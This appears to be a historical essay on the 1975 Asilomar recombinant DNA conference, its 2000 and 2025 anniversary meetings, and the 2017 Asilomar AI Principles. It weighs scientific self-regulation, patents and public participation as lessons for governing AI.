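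The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this seven-month pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Grace, like Eden, concludes that everyone observed it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence is largely what scientists knew about each other's work, but the field was small enough for them to know a good deal. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, set aside his own polio experiments.

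### The debates of February 1975

The conference opened on 24 February with more than 140 scientists from 16 countries, most of them American and nearly all of them men. A few lawyers and officials and a sizeable group of journalists also attended. Three working groups had prepared proposals, on plasmids, on animal viruses and on the DNA of higher organisms. Much of the programme was ordinary science, because the organisers thought people would get bored discussing only risks.

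The participants struggled to agree. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines, and complained that nobody could measure the risks. Stanley Falkow, a member of the plasmid group, thought that virologists had too much influence and that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with bacteria. Grace found that Berg, Watson and Singer had all noticed that their colleagues considered their own experiments safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his own concerns if they had affected his work.

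The lawyers spoke on the last evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking for a place on the programme, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if recombinant DNA hurt someone. Berg recalled that the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience". Alexander Capron, another law professor, told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because this was a social decision. The scientists seem to have accepted Dworkin's point more readily than Capron's, since by the next day they had judged the risks themselves.

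The organising committee of Berg, Baltimore, Singer, Sydney Brenner and Richard Roblin wrote recommendations through the night. They had hoped to present these as their own statement without a vote, because they did not expect agreement, but the participants insisted on voting and approved the recommendations overwhelmingly. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against. The organisers then edited the text, which annoyed some who had voted for it.

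Cohen and Boyer later claimed the atmosphere was so unpleasant that people were afraid to speak or vote as they believed. If so, the consensus was weaker than it looked. But both men had reasons to dislike restrictions on a technique they had invented, and three prominent scientists did vote no.

### Matching containment to risk

The conference replaced the moratorium with a sliding scale of containment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment as closely as possible, and described four levels of containment.

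| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New organisms that are unlikely to cause much more disease, resist treatment or behave differently in the environment | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
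| Moderate | A real chance of making an organism that causes disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria and plasmids that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Possible severe danger to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and plasmids |

Copying DNA between bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only the minimal level of containment. Frog DNA could go into bacteria at the low level. DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, needed the moderate level because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Most of the animal-virus work deferred in 1974 could resume at the moderate level, in weakened bacteria.

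The weakened bacteria were the main new idea. Besides relying on walls, filters and careful staff, a laboratory could use a strain of *E. coli* that would die if it got out. Participants thought this could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". The strains were still in development in February 1975, so the conference permitted some experiments only once the strains were ready.

Three kinds of experiment remained off limits: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make harmful products. Berg and colleagues called all their risk ratings interim, warned that the first would be "difficult and intuitive", and wanted annual meetings to revise the ratings.

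### Who had to follow the 1976 guidelines

The day after the conference ended, the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted interim rules based on the statement. The NIH did not issue permanent guidelines until 23 June 1976. At a public hearing on the draft, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss pointed out that scientists who did these experiments might have an interest in how strict the rules were, and urged the NIH to consult other people as well.

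Yi cites the historian Susan Wright, who sorted the other objections into three groups. Some critics thought the experiments would multiply before anyone understood the risks. Some wanted more public representation. The rest pointed out that work without government funding would not have to follow the guidelines. The NIH nonetheless issued the guidelines much as its scientific advisers had recommended.

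The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, and a few other funding bodies adopted them too. The requirement covered nearly all academic biologists in the United States, since the NIH paid for most of their research. A biologist who broke the rules could lose a grant, but the guidelines were not law. Companies and privately funded laboratories did not have to follow them, and other countries wrote their own.

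Grace reports that companies followed the guidelines anyway, and more carefully than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and more to lose from an accident. In one well-documented breach, Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), began copying the rat insulin gene in January 1977 with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. By Yi's account, Ullrich mistakenly thought the plasmid was ready for use. His colleagues discovered the error on 4 February but continued working with the copies until early March, and later destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory, also at UCSF, wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

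Copying the human insulin gene from natural DNA required the highest level of containment, so Genentech, the company Boyer had helped to found, had chemists build an artificial version of the gene, to which the strictest rules did not apply. Yi treats this as a way of avoiding regulation, which it was, but it arguably also served the purpose of the rules. The scientists of 1975 were afraid of unknown viral genes hidden in fragments of animal DNA, and an artificial gene with a known sequence contains none.

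### Weapons, ethics and the public

In his opening remarks in February 1975, Baltimore asked participants to leave aside the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the new technique. Yi takes this from Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist whose 1982 history of the controversy, *Genetic Alchemy*, is still a main source for critics.

Wright considers the exclusions essential to the organisers' purpose. In an email quoted in Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*, she calls the conference "an inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. The documents partly support her view. Berg and his co-signatories had asked the NIH for guidelines seven months before anyone met to discuss whether guidelines were the right answer. The conference was therefore choosing the content of the rules more than the kind of rules to have,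 though this doesn't prove that they kept other subjects out to protect the plan.

The conference had a better excuse for leaving out biological weapons than for its other omissions. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, people at the time thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely settled the matter. They were wrong, because the Soviet Union had signed the convention but was secretly expanding its weapons programme. One working group did warn about military uses and recommended a ban by treaty. The historian Matthew Cobb, whom Wain-Hobson also quotes, calls weapons one of the technique's most significant implications and notes that the final statement sidestepped them. Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. If he was right,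 the omission did less harm than Cobb's criticism suggests.

The organisers also considered inviting Signer, Mertz's former teacher. When one of them asked him about the risks of hybrid organisms, Signer offered to talk about eugenics and about who should control the direction of research. He belonged to a group of activist scientists who believed scientists alone should not decide who benefits from genetic engineering and who bears the risks. The organisers did not invite him. The historian Charles Weiner later wrote that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends".

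In a 1974 talk at MIT, Baltimore gave one reason for the coming conference, describing it as a way of "avoiding governmental responses" that would constrict researchers too much. Stevens and Newman (2025), who campaign against much of modern biotechnology, quote the remark in *Asilomar déjà vu?* and treat it as an admission. But Baltimore also said in the talk that scientists were caught between their own interests and the public's, which suggests he was not trying to hide the conflict.

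Berg and Baltimore both defended the narrow agenda in their interviews with Grace. They thought the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and that the same format would fail for a subject like stem cells, where people disagree about values. This is a fair defence, since scientists could agree in four days on which experiments needed safety precautions but would never have agreed on eugenics. But leaving out a question is harmless only if someone else will answer it, and the organisers did not arrange for anyone to do so.

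Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha made the broader case against the conference in 2015, when biologists were proposing it as a model for gene editing. *CRISPR Democracy*, their article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that scientists first reduce a question to the risks they understand best, then treat other people's objections as ignorance of the science. The scientists at Asilomar discussed modified organisms escaping from laboratories but not companies releasing them on purpose, and genetically modified crops later caused decades of conflict over trade, patents and food.

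Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha go too far in claiming that the differences between laboratory and industrial scale never entered the discussion. Berg and colleagues wrote that large-scale work seemed riskier and needed stricter containment, deferred some of it, and warned of "serious problems" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. The criticism is stronger on patents, farmers and food security, which the conference statement does not mention.

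Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." "In private" is an exaggeration, since reporters attended, and Berg thought their attendance was one reason the conference succeeded. But reporters could only describe the decisions. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) notes that social scientists and historians have criticised the organisers for endangering trust in science by keeping the public out of the main discussions. Hurlbut similarly thinks the conference left behind a habit of self-regulation more than any particular rules, and that this habit may win public acquiescence for a while but eventually produces distrust. His claim is hard to test because many other things also affected trust in science over those fifty years, though the distrust of the first two years is much easier to document.

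### A patent application and a company

Commerce was not on the agenda either, although commercial use was closer than most participants knew. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria carrying animal genes might one day make insulin for diabetics. Niels Reimers, who managed inventions for Stanford, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent on the technique. Cohen filed an invention disclosure on 24 June. A month later he and Boyer signed the letter that asked other scientists to defer certain uses of the same technique, and in November Stanford applied for the patent.

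Stanford's lawyer asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors to sign away any claim to be inventors on the patent application. Morrow and Robert Helling refused. In January 1975 Morrow wrote to Cohen and Boyer asking how they could patent methods that the NIH had mainly paid for. He also wrote to Berg, who was preparing for the conference. Two weeks before it opened, Reimers told a Stanford administrator that it was awkward to apply for a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Berg feared that publicity about the patent would disrupt the discussion of safety.

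At the conference, Helling asked Cohen about the patent application, and Cohen refused to discuss it. Most participants did not know about it. The conference statement correctly said that the new techniques had not yet been put to practical use, but the patent application on them had been filed several months earlier. In March 1975, the US patent office accepted most of the claims on the process in an initial decision. Boyer and a young investor, Robert Swanson, founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines.

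None of this shows that the hope of profit weakened the containment rules. Cohen said he would not gain personally from the patent and that the money should go to the university, not to businesses. He had the clearest stake in the technique, and the recommendations passed despite his vote against them. But the other participants were judging the risks of a technology without knowing that a leading university had applied to patent it. Berg did know, and had decided that they were better off not discussing it.

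Stanford planned to use the patent to promote safety. In June 1976 Cohen told a meeting at MIT that companies would have to follow the NIH guidelines to get a licence, which would have extended the guidelines to some of the people they didn't cover. Reimers was less confident, and had written to the NIH in 1974 that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists. Considering the race to copy the insulin gene, Yi sees little evidence that patents controlled how anyone used the technology.

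### The hearing in Cambridge

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard could build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who disliked the university and enjoyed the fight, suggested to reporters that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" Science for the People, the activist organisation to which Signer's group belonged, handed out a flyer warning residents about new and possibly dangerous bacteria.

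Singer of the NIH testified, along with scientists from Harvard and MIT who disagreed with each other in public. The hearing went on until one in the morning. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of city residents that included a nun, an engineer, a community activist and an ethicist.

The board members taught themselves the subject by visiting laboratories, hearing more than 100 hours of testimony, and staging a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a fellow Nobel laureate who opposed the research. They recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra local safeguards, and Cambridge became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA. Because it was a law rather than a grant condition, it also applied to laboratories that took no federal money, which closed the gap critics had pointed out at the NIH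 hearing.

The organisers of the 1975 conference had worried that outsiders would impose crude restrictions. But a Cambridge board with no experts in the field studied the evidence for months and reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts, except that it made the rules enforceable. Including this episode, which the usual account omits, considerably changes the lesson of Asilomar. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, which introduces an essay by the historian Luis Campos, published in *Science* in 2026, partly credits the board's policies with making Cambridge a global centre of biotechnology. That fits Scheffler's argument about local rules, though Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted some companies anyway.

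Cambridge was also lucky. The outcome depended on giving ordinary people enough time to learn about the research, but Vellucci had presented it as a threat from Dr Frankenstein, and another council might have voted for a permanent ban that same night.

### How the rules loosened

Other American cities began to consider restrictions, and so did Congress. One proposal of early 1977 would have punished violations of the NIH guidelines with prison or fines of up to $50,000. Senator Kennedy wanted an 11-member national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. Berg, who had started the discussion, spent much of his time opposing the bills, and he told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

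None of the bills became law. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and the feared accidents did not happen. In early 1978 Berg drafted a revision of his 1974 letter, noting that more than 250 studies had found no sign of harm. He never needed to publish it, because Kennedy dropped his own bill. Berg later told Grace that the prospect of commercial products had also made people lose interest in a ban. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

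Berg and colleagues had written in 1975 that many hazards might prove less serious than they suspected, so the early loosening does not mean the system failed. Other parts of the system lasted much longer. Laboratories still sort dangerous work into four levels of containment. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee oversaw the development of synthetic insulin and operated until 2019, when a new panel took over its work. The NIH has since ended that panel too, according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

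### Grace's verdict

Besides Berg and Baltimore, Grace interviewed the Harvard geneticist George Church and Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Berger helped her list the features that make AI safety work look unlikely to succeed. Recombinant DNA shared several of them, since the risk was new and hard to analyse, and nobody could safely learn by trial and error.

Grace finds that the biologists were good at achieving their immediate aims. Scientists observed the moratorium, the conference produced recommendations, and the NIH turned them into guidelines that people mostly followed. But she judges that the dangers were "close to non-existent", and experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known this. Watson compared the episode to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. Grace answers such criticism by arguing that a small chance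 of a catastrophe can justify precautions, so the scientists weren't necessarily wrong to take them.

She does credit the conference with an unplanned benefit. Many biologists had come from other fields and never learned to handle microbes, and the new rules forced them to learn. The conference probably also averted regulation and improved scientists' relations with the public. MIRI adds that whether this was good for society depends on whether such research is better off unregulated, a question outside the study's scope.

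In the part of the study most useful for AI, Grace considers what would have happened if recombinant DNA had been as dangerous as people feared. The scientists could have moved many experiments to a stricter containment level, and they had already shown they could forbid a few. Grace is unsure that they would have closed down a large part of their field. The scientists wanted to continue their experiments and keep the government out, and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

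Even the precautions the participants took might not have been enough. The weakened *E. coli* later proved hardier than its designers had thought. Grace imagines that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that safety rules halve the number of escapes. The rules would halve the harm if the organisms caused only a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month.

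## The anniversary meetings of 2000 and 2025

In February 2000 Alexander Capron brought many leaders of the 1975 conference back to Asilomar. He was the law professor who had told them they were not competent to weigh the risks of their experiments against the benefits. Capron also invited social scientists, historians, ethicists and government officials to the 2000 meeting. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, an excerpt from a 2015 article, he recalls that he wanted them to discuss whether the outcome of 1975 was still possible, or even desirable.

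### Doubts about repeating 1975

About 50 people came. According to Capron, they agreed that the 1975 conference had succeeded only because its organisers had deliberately narrowed the discussion to safety. Soraya de Chadarevian, a historian of science, wrote in 2005 that even scientists who admired the conference thought it had depended on unique conditions.

By 2000 the controversies had spread well beyond the laboratory. Lemaux's talk at the meeting, *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2000), covered genetically modified crops. People were also arguing about germline engineering, which changes the genes that children inherit. The Center for Genetics and Society's open letter to the participants, *Say "No" To Germline Engineering* (2000), warned that a growing number of noted scientists found it acceptable. The sliding scale of containment from 1975 might reassure someone who feared that bacteria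 would escape, but it could not settle a dispute with someone who thought nobody should alter inherited genes.

The participants were also worried about money. Krieger (2000), in *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits*, a newspaper report from the meeting, connects this worry with the death of 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger five months earlier in a gene therapy experiment at the University of Pennsylvania. The director of the institute that developed the therapy had founded a company that helped finance the institute. After Gelsinger's death, medical centres reported 691 serious adverse events in gene therapy experiments to the NIH, and a congressman's review found that 652 of these reports were late. Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the NIH, said that entrepreneurs were keeping bad results secret by calling them "proprietary". Maxine Singer, one of the organisers in 1975, said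 that she and her colleagues had not foreseen venture capital, or researchers who invest in their own work and "keep adverse effects quiet".

This comparison makes 1975 look a little better than it was, because Stanford had already applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Matthew Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, argues that if news of the patent had come out before or during the conference, people would have seen self-regulation as a way of getting rich quick. If he is right, the organisers of 1975 owed some of their credibility to the patent application being secret, whereas the commercial interests in 2000 were much too large to hide.

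The meeting produced no formal statement. Capron concluded that a group dominated by scientists was now "too self-interested and unrepresentative" to take on such wide-ranging issues. He thought that experts could help clarify the questions but that policy should come from a more democratic process.

### A wider invitation in 2025

The organisers of the fiftieth anniversary meeting tried to make the group more representative. "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology" ran from 23 to 26 February 2025 and drew about 300 people from 25 countries. Luis Campos organised it with Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, and the Science History Institute. The participants included scientists, regulators, company founders, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups. About 60 were younger researchers, whom the organisers called "next-generation leaders". Visitors could listen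 to recordings of the 1975 debates in the chapel where they had taken place.

Participants worked on five themes:

- research on pathogens, and biological weapons
- AI and biotechnology
- synthetic cells, which researchers hope to build from scratch
- engineered organisms outside the laboratory, in bodies and the environment
- how to frame the future of biotechnology.

AI was a new subject for the biologists, though AI researchers had drafted principles for their own field at the same site in 2017.

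### Three memories of 1975

In his welcome address, Campos described three competing ways of remembering the 1975 meeting: as responsible self-governance, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elitist, self-serving attempt to escape regulation. People who took part in the meeting have supplied evidence for each.

At the 2000 meeting, Berg said that the main achievement of the 1975 conference was public trust. Watson thought the conference was a waste of time. He called it "an exercise in the theater of the absurd" and, according to Distillations, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Berg and Singer (1995) partly agreed with him about the danger. They reported an overwhelming consensus that the people who had seen no risk were correct, since scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

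Chadarevian points to the guest list as support for the memory of Asilomar as a self-serving escape from regulation. The organisers invited only scientists who had worked with recombinant DNA or planned to, and they left out radical critics such as Science for the People. She also cites a history of the controversy by Watson and John Tooze, who recalled that scientists didn't want overconfident lawyers or self-appointed bioethicists to block their experiments. So although Watson thought the rules were pointless, his account also supports the view that scientists wrote them to keep outsiders away. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Capron similarly says the lawyers warned the scientists that if they didn't take the lead, people who knew and cared less about the field would step in.

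These memories conflict less than they seem to, because a scientist can take a risk seriously, turn out to be wrong about its size, and hope all along to keep Congress from regulating the research. The main disagreement is over what to do next time. People who admire the 1975 meeting want the experts to meet again, while people who remember it as an escape from regulation don't want the experts to decide.

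Some of those people objected to the 2025 meeting while it was under way. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that 49 organisations and 41 individuals signed a statement rejecting it as "a closed-door event of screened participants". Several scientists critical of biotechnology had applied to attend but did not get in. Campos had hoped to revive what he called a different spirit of Asilomar, in which people come together face to face. The idea is attractive, but it doesn't settle who gets invited or what they should do afterwards.

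### The 27 entreaties

The 1975 conference ended with one statement, but the participants in 2025 couldn't agree on even one statement per theme. They left with nearly 30 outlines and spent about three months revising them online. Campos and his colleagues published every document that at least 10 percent of the attendees, or about 30 people, would sign, for a total of 27.

They called these documents "entreaties". Cobb, who attended as both a contributor and an observer, explains that this allowed people to sign without agreeing with every detail. The low threshold had the same purpose, but it also meant an entreaty could pass when nine in ten participants opposed it or had no interest in it. Two entreaties dealt with the use of biotechnology in conservation, for example to bring back extinct animals, and both only set out the arguments on each side.

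Other entreaties were much more specific. One condemned biological weapons. Another listed the hazards to consider before releasing an engineered organism into the environment, and how far they can be measured. Cobb calls the entreaty on AI the most detailed. In it, Vicky Yao and Todd Treangen, computer scientists at Rice, and their co-authors proposed "data access levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that grew out of the 1975 meeting, which would let fewer people use riskier AI models. They also wanted companies that make biological molecules to order to screen for dangerous new designs as well as known ones.

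The group that discussed access to data had a recent example of the problem in Evo 2, an AI model that predicts and generates DNA sequences. According to Rice University, its developers had left the sequences of known human viral pathogens out of its training data, but within a month of its publication a user had put them back in and posted the result on GitHub. The developers had held back much as Berg did in 1971, but they could not stop people who downloaded the model from adding the data. Yao, Treangen and their colleagues therefore warned that access levels would not be enough on their own.

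### Nerlich on promises and requests

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language people use about science, thinks the change from a statement to entreaties weakened the outcome. On 1 August 2026, Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis that sorted the entreaties into six groups and tried to reconcile the conflicting ones. Nerlich replied that month on her blog, Making Science Public.

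Nerlich's argument draws on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy about what people do by saying things. The philosopher John Searle classed promises as "commissives", which commit the speaker to a course of action, and requests as "directives", which are attempts to get someone else to act. Nerlich treats the 1975 statement as a commissive, because the scientists promised not to proceed without containment. In 1976 the NIH turned their promise into official guidelines. She compares this step to a "declaration", in which someone with the right authority changes the situation by speaking, as a chair does by adjourning a meeting.

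The entreaties, by contrast, are directives. Their signatories asked researchers, regulators and others to engage with an issue, but promised nothing themselves. Nerlich concludes that this gives a regulator nothing to turn into policy. She thinks the many voices of 2025 were more honest than a consensus that may never have existed, but much harder to hold to account.

This distinction is useful, but it oversimplifies what happened in 1975. Berg and his co-signatories had asked the NIH in 1974 to write guidelines, and the NIH granted the request. A regulator can also adopt a sensible proposal from people who have not promised to follow it. A funding agency, for instance, could make data access levels a condition of its grants. The scientists' promise helped by showing the NIH that most of the people subject to the rules would accept them.

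Nerlich's argument is stronger for the time before a regulator acts. Scientists who joined the 1974 moratorium put off experiments for seven months while they waited for rules, whereas the entreaties don't require anyone to put off anything while a government considers them.

### Whether wider participation must cost commitment

Cobb's account suggests that the 2025 meeting produced requests because no single issue mattered more than the rest, not because the organisers invited too many kinds of people. The 1975 conference had one limited aim, which the participants could achieve with a vote. In 2025, even 300 molecular biologists would have struggled to write one statement about biological weapons, synthetic cells and the ownership of Indigenous knowledge.

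Cobb also thinks the participants of 1975 accepted their own rules because they feared harsher federal ones. In 2025 the Trump administration was cutting research budgets and seemed unlikely to regulate biotechnology much, so scientists had little to gain by promising to restrain themselves.

In *The new “Spirit of Asilomar”*, Naomi Kosmehl (2025) doubts that participation was very wide. She works for Save Our Seeds, a group critical of genetic engineering, and attended as one of the next-generation leaders. By her account, most participants worked in biotechnology, mainly in the United States, and those from the Global South had no part in organising the working groups. More sympathetic participants made similar observations. In *On Trust*, one of the entreaties, Kong (2025) calls the 300 participants "our own collective bubble", and an attendee writing for ISAAA AfriCenter was one of only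 a few Africans there.

Kosmehl heard the most resistance to commitment from people working in the field. One scientist told her, "I don't want to be governed, I want to move fast". When someone suggested refusing money from the Pentagon's DARPA, another participant replied that they would have no projects left. A group working on "environmental safety levels" for engineered organisms eventually proposed dropping the word "safety", partly so that the name would reflect the benefits of releasing the organisms. Some sessions turned into discussions of how to lobby ministers. Kosmehl is a critic reporting private conversations, and Cobb found the mood more hopeful than she did. But Modesta Abugu, who wrote favourably about the meeting for NC State, a university in North Carolina, shared her complaint about publicity, writing that public engagement "must move beyond public relations".

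If Kosmehl is right, a narrower meeting of biotechnologists might have committed itself to even less. But inviting a wide range of people did not guarantee a full discussion. Cobb noticed that nobody debated the genetic engineering of human embryos. The participants also said little about "gain of function" experiments, which test how dangerous natural viruses could become, although the organisers had raised the subject.

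Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers better evidence that a process can include outsiders and still produce commitments, because the city turned the recommendations of a board of residents into law. Scheffler finds that local laws on recombinant DNA multiplied around Boston even as people became less worried about its hazards, because biotechnology companies and their backers liked predictable rules. Unlike the participants in 2025, the Cambridge residents had a single question to answer and a council that could enforce the result.

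Scientists can still make narrow commitments. Shortly before the 2025 meeting, a group that included the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala called for a moratorium on "mirror life". Such organisms would be built from mirror images of natural molecules and might evade the immune system. GMWatch notes that some scientists involved in this research want to ban it. As in 1974, the call concerned one kind of experiment and came partly from people whose own work it would limit.

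Even so, a promise from everyone at Asilomar in 2025 would have achieved less than the promise of 1975. Michael Imperiale, who co-chaired the theme on AI and biotechnology, told Michigan Public that so few people did this kind of work in 1975 that they could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widely available, and he finds it hard to imagine another meeting like the original. He also now believes that researchers should not be the only people with a say. The groups that rejected the 2025 meeting wanted governments to regulate biotechnology through agencies with political authority and financial independence.

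## The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

AI researchers met at Asilomar twice to discuss the future of their field before biologists discussed AI there in 2025. A panel in 2009 mostly tried to calm public fears. A much larger conference in January 2017 produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements about how people should develop and use AI. Thousands of people have signed the principles and California's legislature endorsed them, but they are not binding.

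### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, 19 of whom came to Asilomar for two days in February 2009.

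The site's history was only part of the reason for choosing it. In the panel's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that they picked Asilomar "primarily because it is simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the association with the 1975 conference, because they shared the biologists' sense of social responsibility and hoped to write an equally clear report. But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there", because the biologists had faced an urgent decision during a moratorium, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

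The panel doubted that AI would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. One subgroup wanted scientists to explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely. The warnings in 2009 came mostly from futurists and science-fiction writers, whereas in 1975 the specialists had raised concerns themselves. The panel did recommend research on ways to check how complex systems behave, and it warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI to study people and secretly attack them.

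About five years later, Selman reported in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computers were finally starting to see and hear. He now described the 2009 meeting as "modeled after" the 1975 conference, but explained why the biologists' solution would not work for AI. The biologists' experiments posed immediate risks, and they could deal with much of the danger through physical containment and a few bans. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed. He preferred to build safeguards into the AI systems.

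### The January 2017 conference

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, held its conference on "beneficial AI" at Asilomar in the first days of 2017. Horvitz and Selman sat on the organising committee, so the organisers almost certainly knew what the biologists had done there. The Harvard International Review plausibly calls the choice of site "no coincidence", but cites no evidence.

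*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) contains the conference programme, a group photograph with a caption, and a list of people missing from the photograph. The caption and list cover 157 people, one of them unidentified, but omit Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who gave a talk, so attendance was probably around 160. Attendees included Sam Altman; Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI; Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google; and Elon Musk, who was also a sponsor. Many academics also attended, including Katja Grace, who had written the study of the 1975 conference.

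The organisers asked participants not to report who said what. A blogger who attended published general impressions in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) and called the event partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". The programme devoted one afternoon to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the sessions around it covered jobs, law and ethics. Researchers who thought superintelligence was a disreputable subject could therefore come for the other sessions, and then hear respected colleagues applaud work on it. The blogger suspected that this made people look more united than they were.

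### Drafting by survey

The organisers first collected existing proposals for managing AI and condensed them into a list. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), they surveyed the participants before the conference and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed each principle, suggested new ones, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed the participants on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90 percent supported.

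Each principle needed 90 percent support, so about 17 of the roughly 160 participants could block any wording they disliked. By contrast, the organisers of the biologists' 2025 meeting would publish any document that 10 percent of participants agreed to sign. The 2017 principles that survived had to be acceptable to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was and what to do about it, which helps explain why so many are vague. The Slate Star Codex blogger called most of them "generic platitudes" and found it funny to watch brilliant people debate them over lunch. Some participants rolled their eyes, while others became so involved that they nearly came to blows.

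In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers presented the principles as "aspirational goals" and material for discussion rather than as a set of rules.

### The 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains five principles on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. Four of these principles matter most for the comparison with 1975.

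The race-avoidance principle, one of the five on research, is that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". If two teams are close to a valuable breakthrough, both may skip safety tests because whichever team stops to run them could lose the race. Race avoidance is the only principle that is a direct instruction to developers.

Under the safety principle, AI systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The principle doesn't specify who decides whether verification is feasible, so a developer who finds it too difficult could release an unverified system and still claim to have followed the principle.

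The shared-benefit principle is that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Hardly anyone would object to this, but it sets no minimum share and no method for sharing the benefits. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) notes that sharing could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of AI.

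The last principle, the most demanding, would permit superintelligence only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits everyone, "rather than one state or organization". Taken literally, this would rule out an American project to reach superintelligence in order to dominate China. In practice, a government or company can say that everyone will benefit if it gets there first.

Brigitte Nerlich's distinction between promises and requests is hard to apply to the Asilomar principles. Most of them have "AI systems" or "the power conferred by" AI as their grammatical subject, not a person, so it is unclear what a signatory has promised or whom they have asked to act.

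Some signatories had doubts. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle that researchers should not assume any upper limit on what AI will be able to do, but worried that it implied an immediate danger from superhuman AI and would distract people from job losses and terrorism. Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting in 2015 but was not invited to Asilomar, refused to sign. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system, because otherwise the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles reasonably.

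### Signatures and an endorsement from California

The principles gained signatures quickly. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported more than 1,500 by the end of January 2017, and the Institute's page later showed 5,720. Blue and Hogan credit the principles with helping to set the agenda for the many AI ethics statements that followed.

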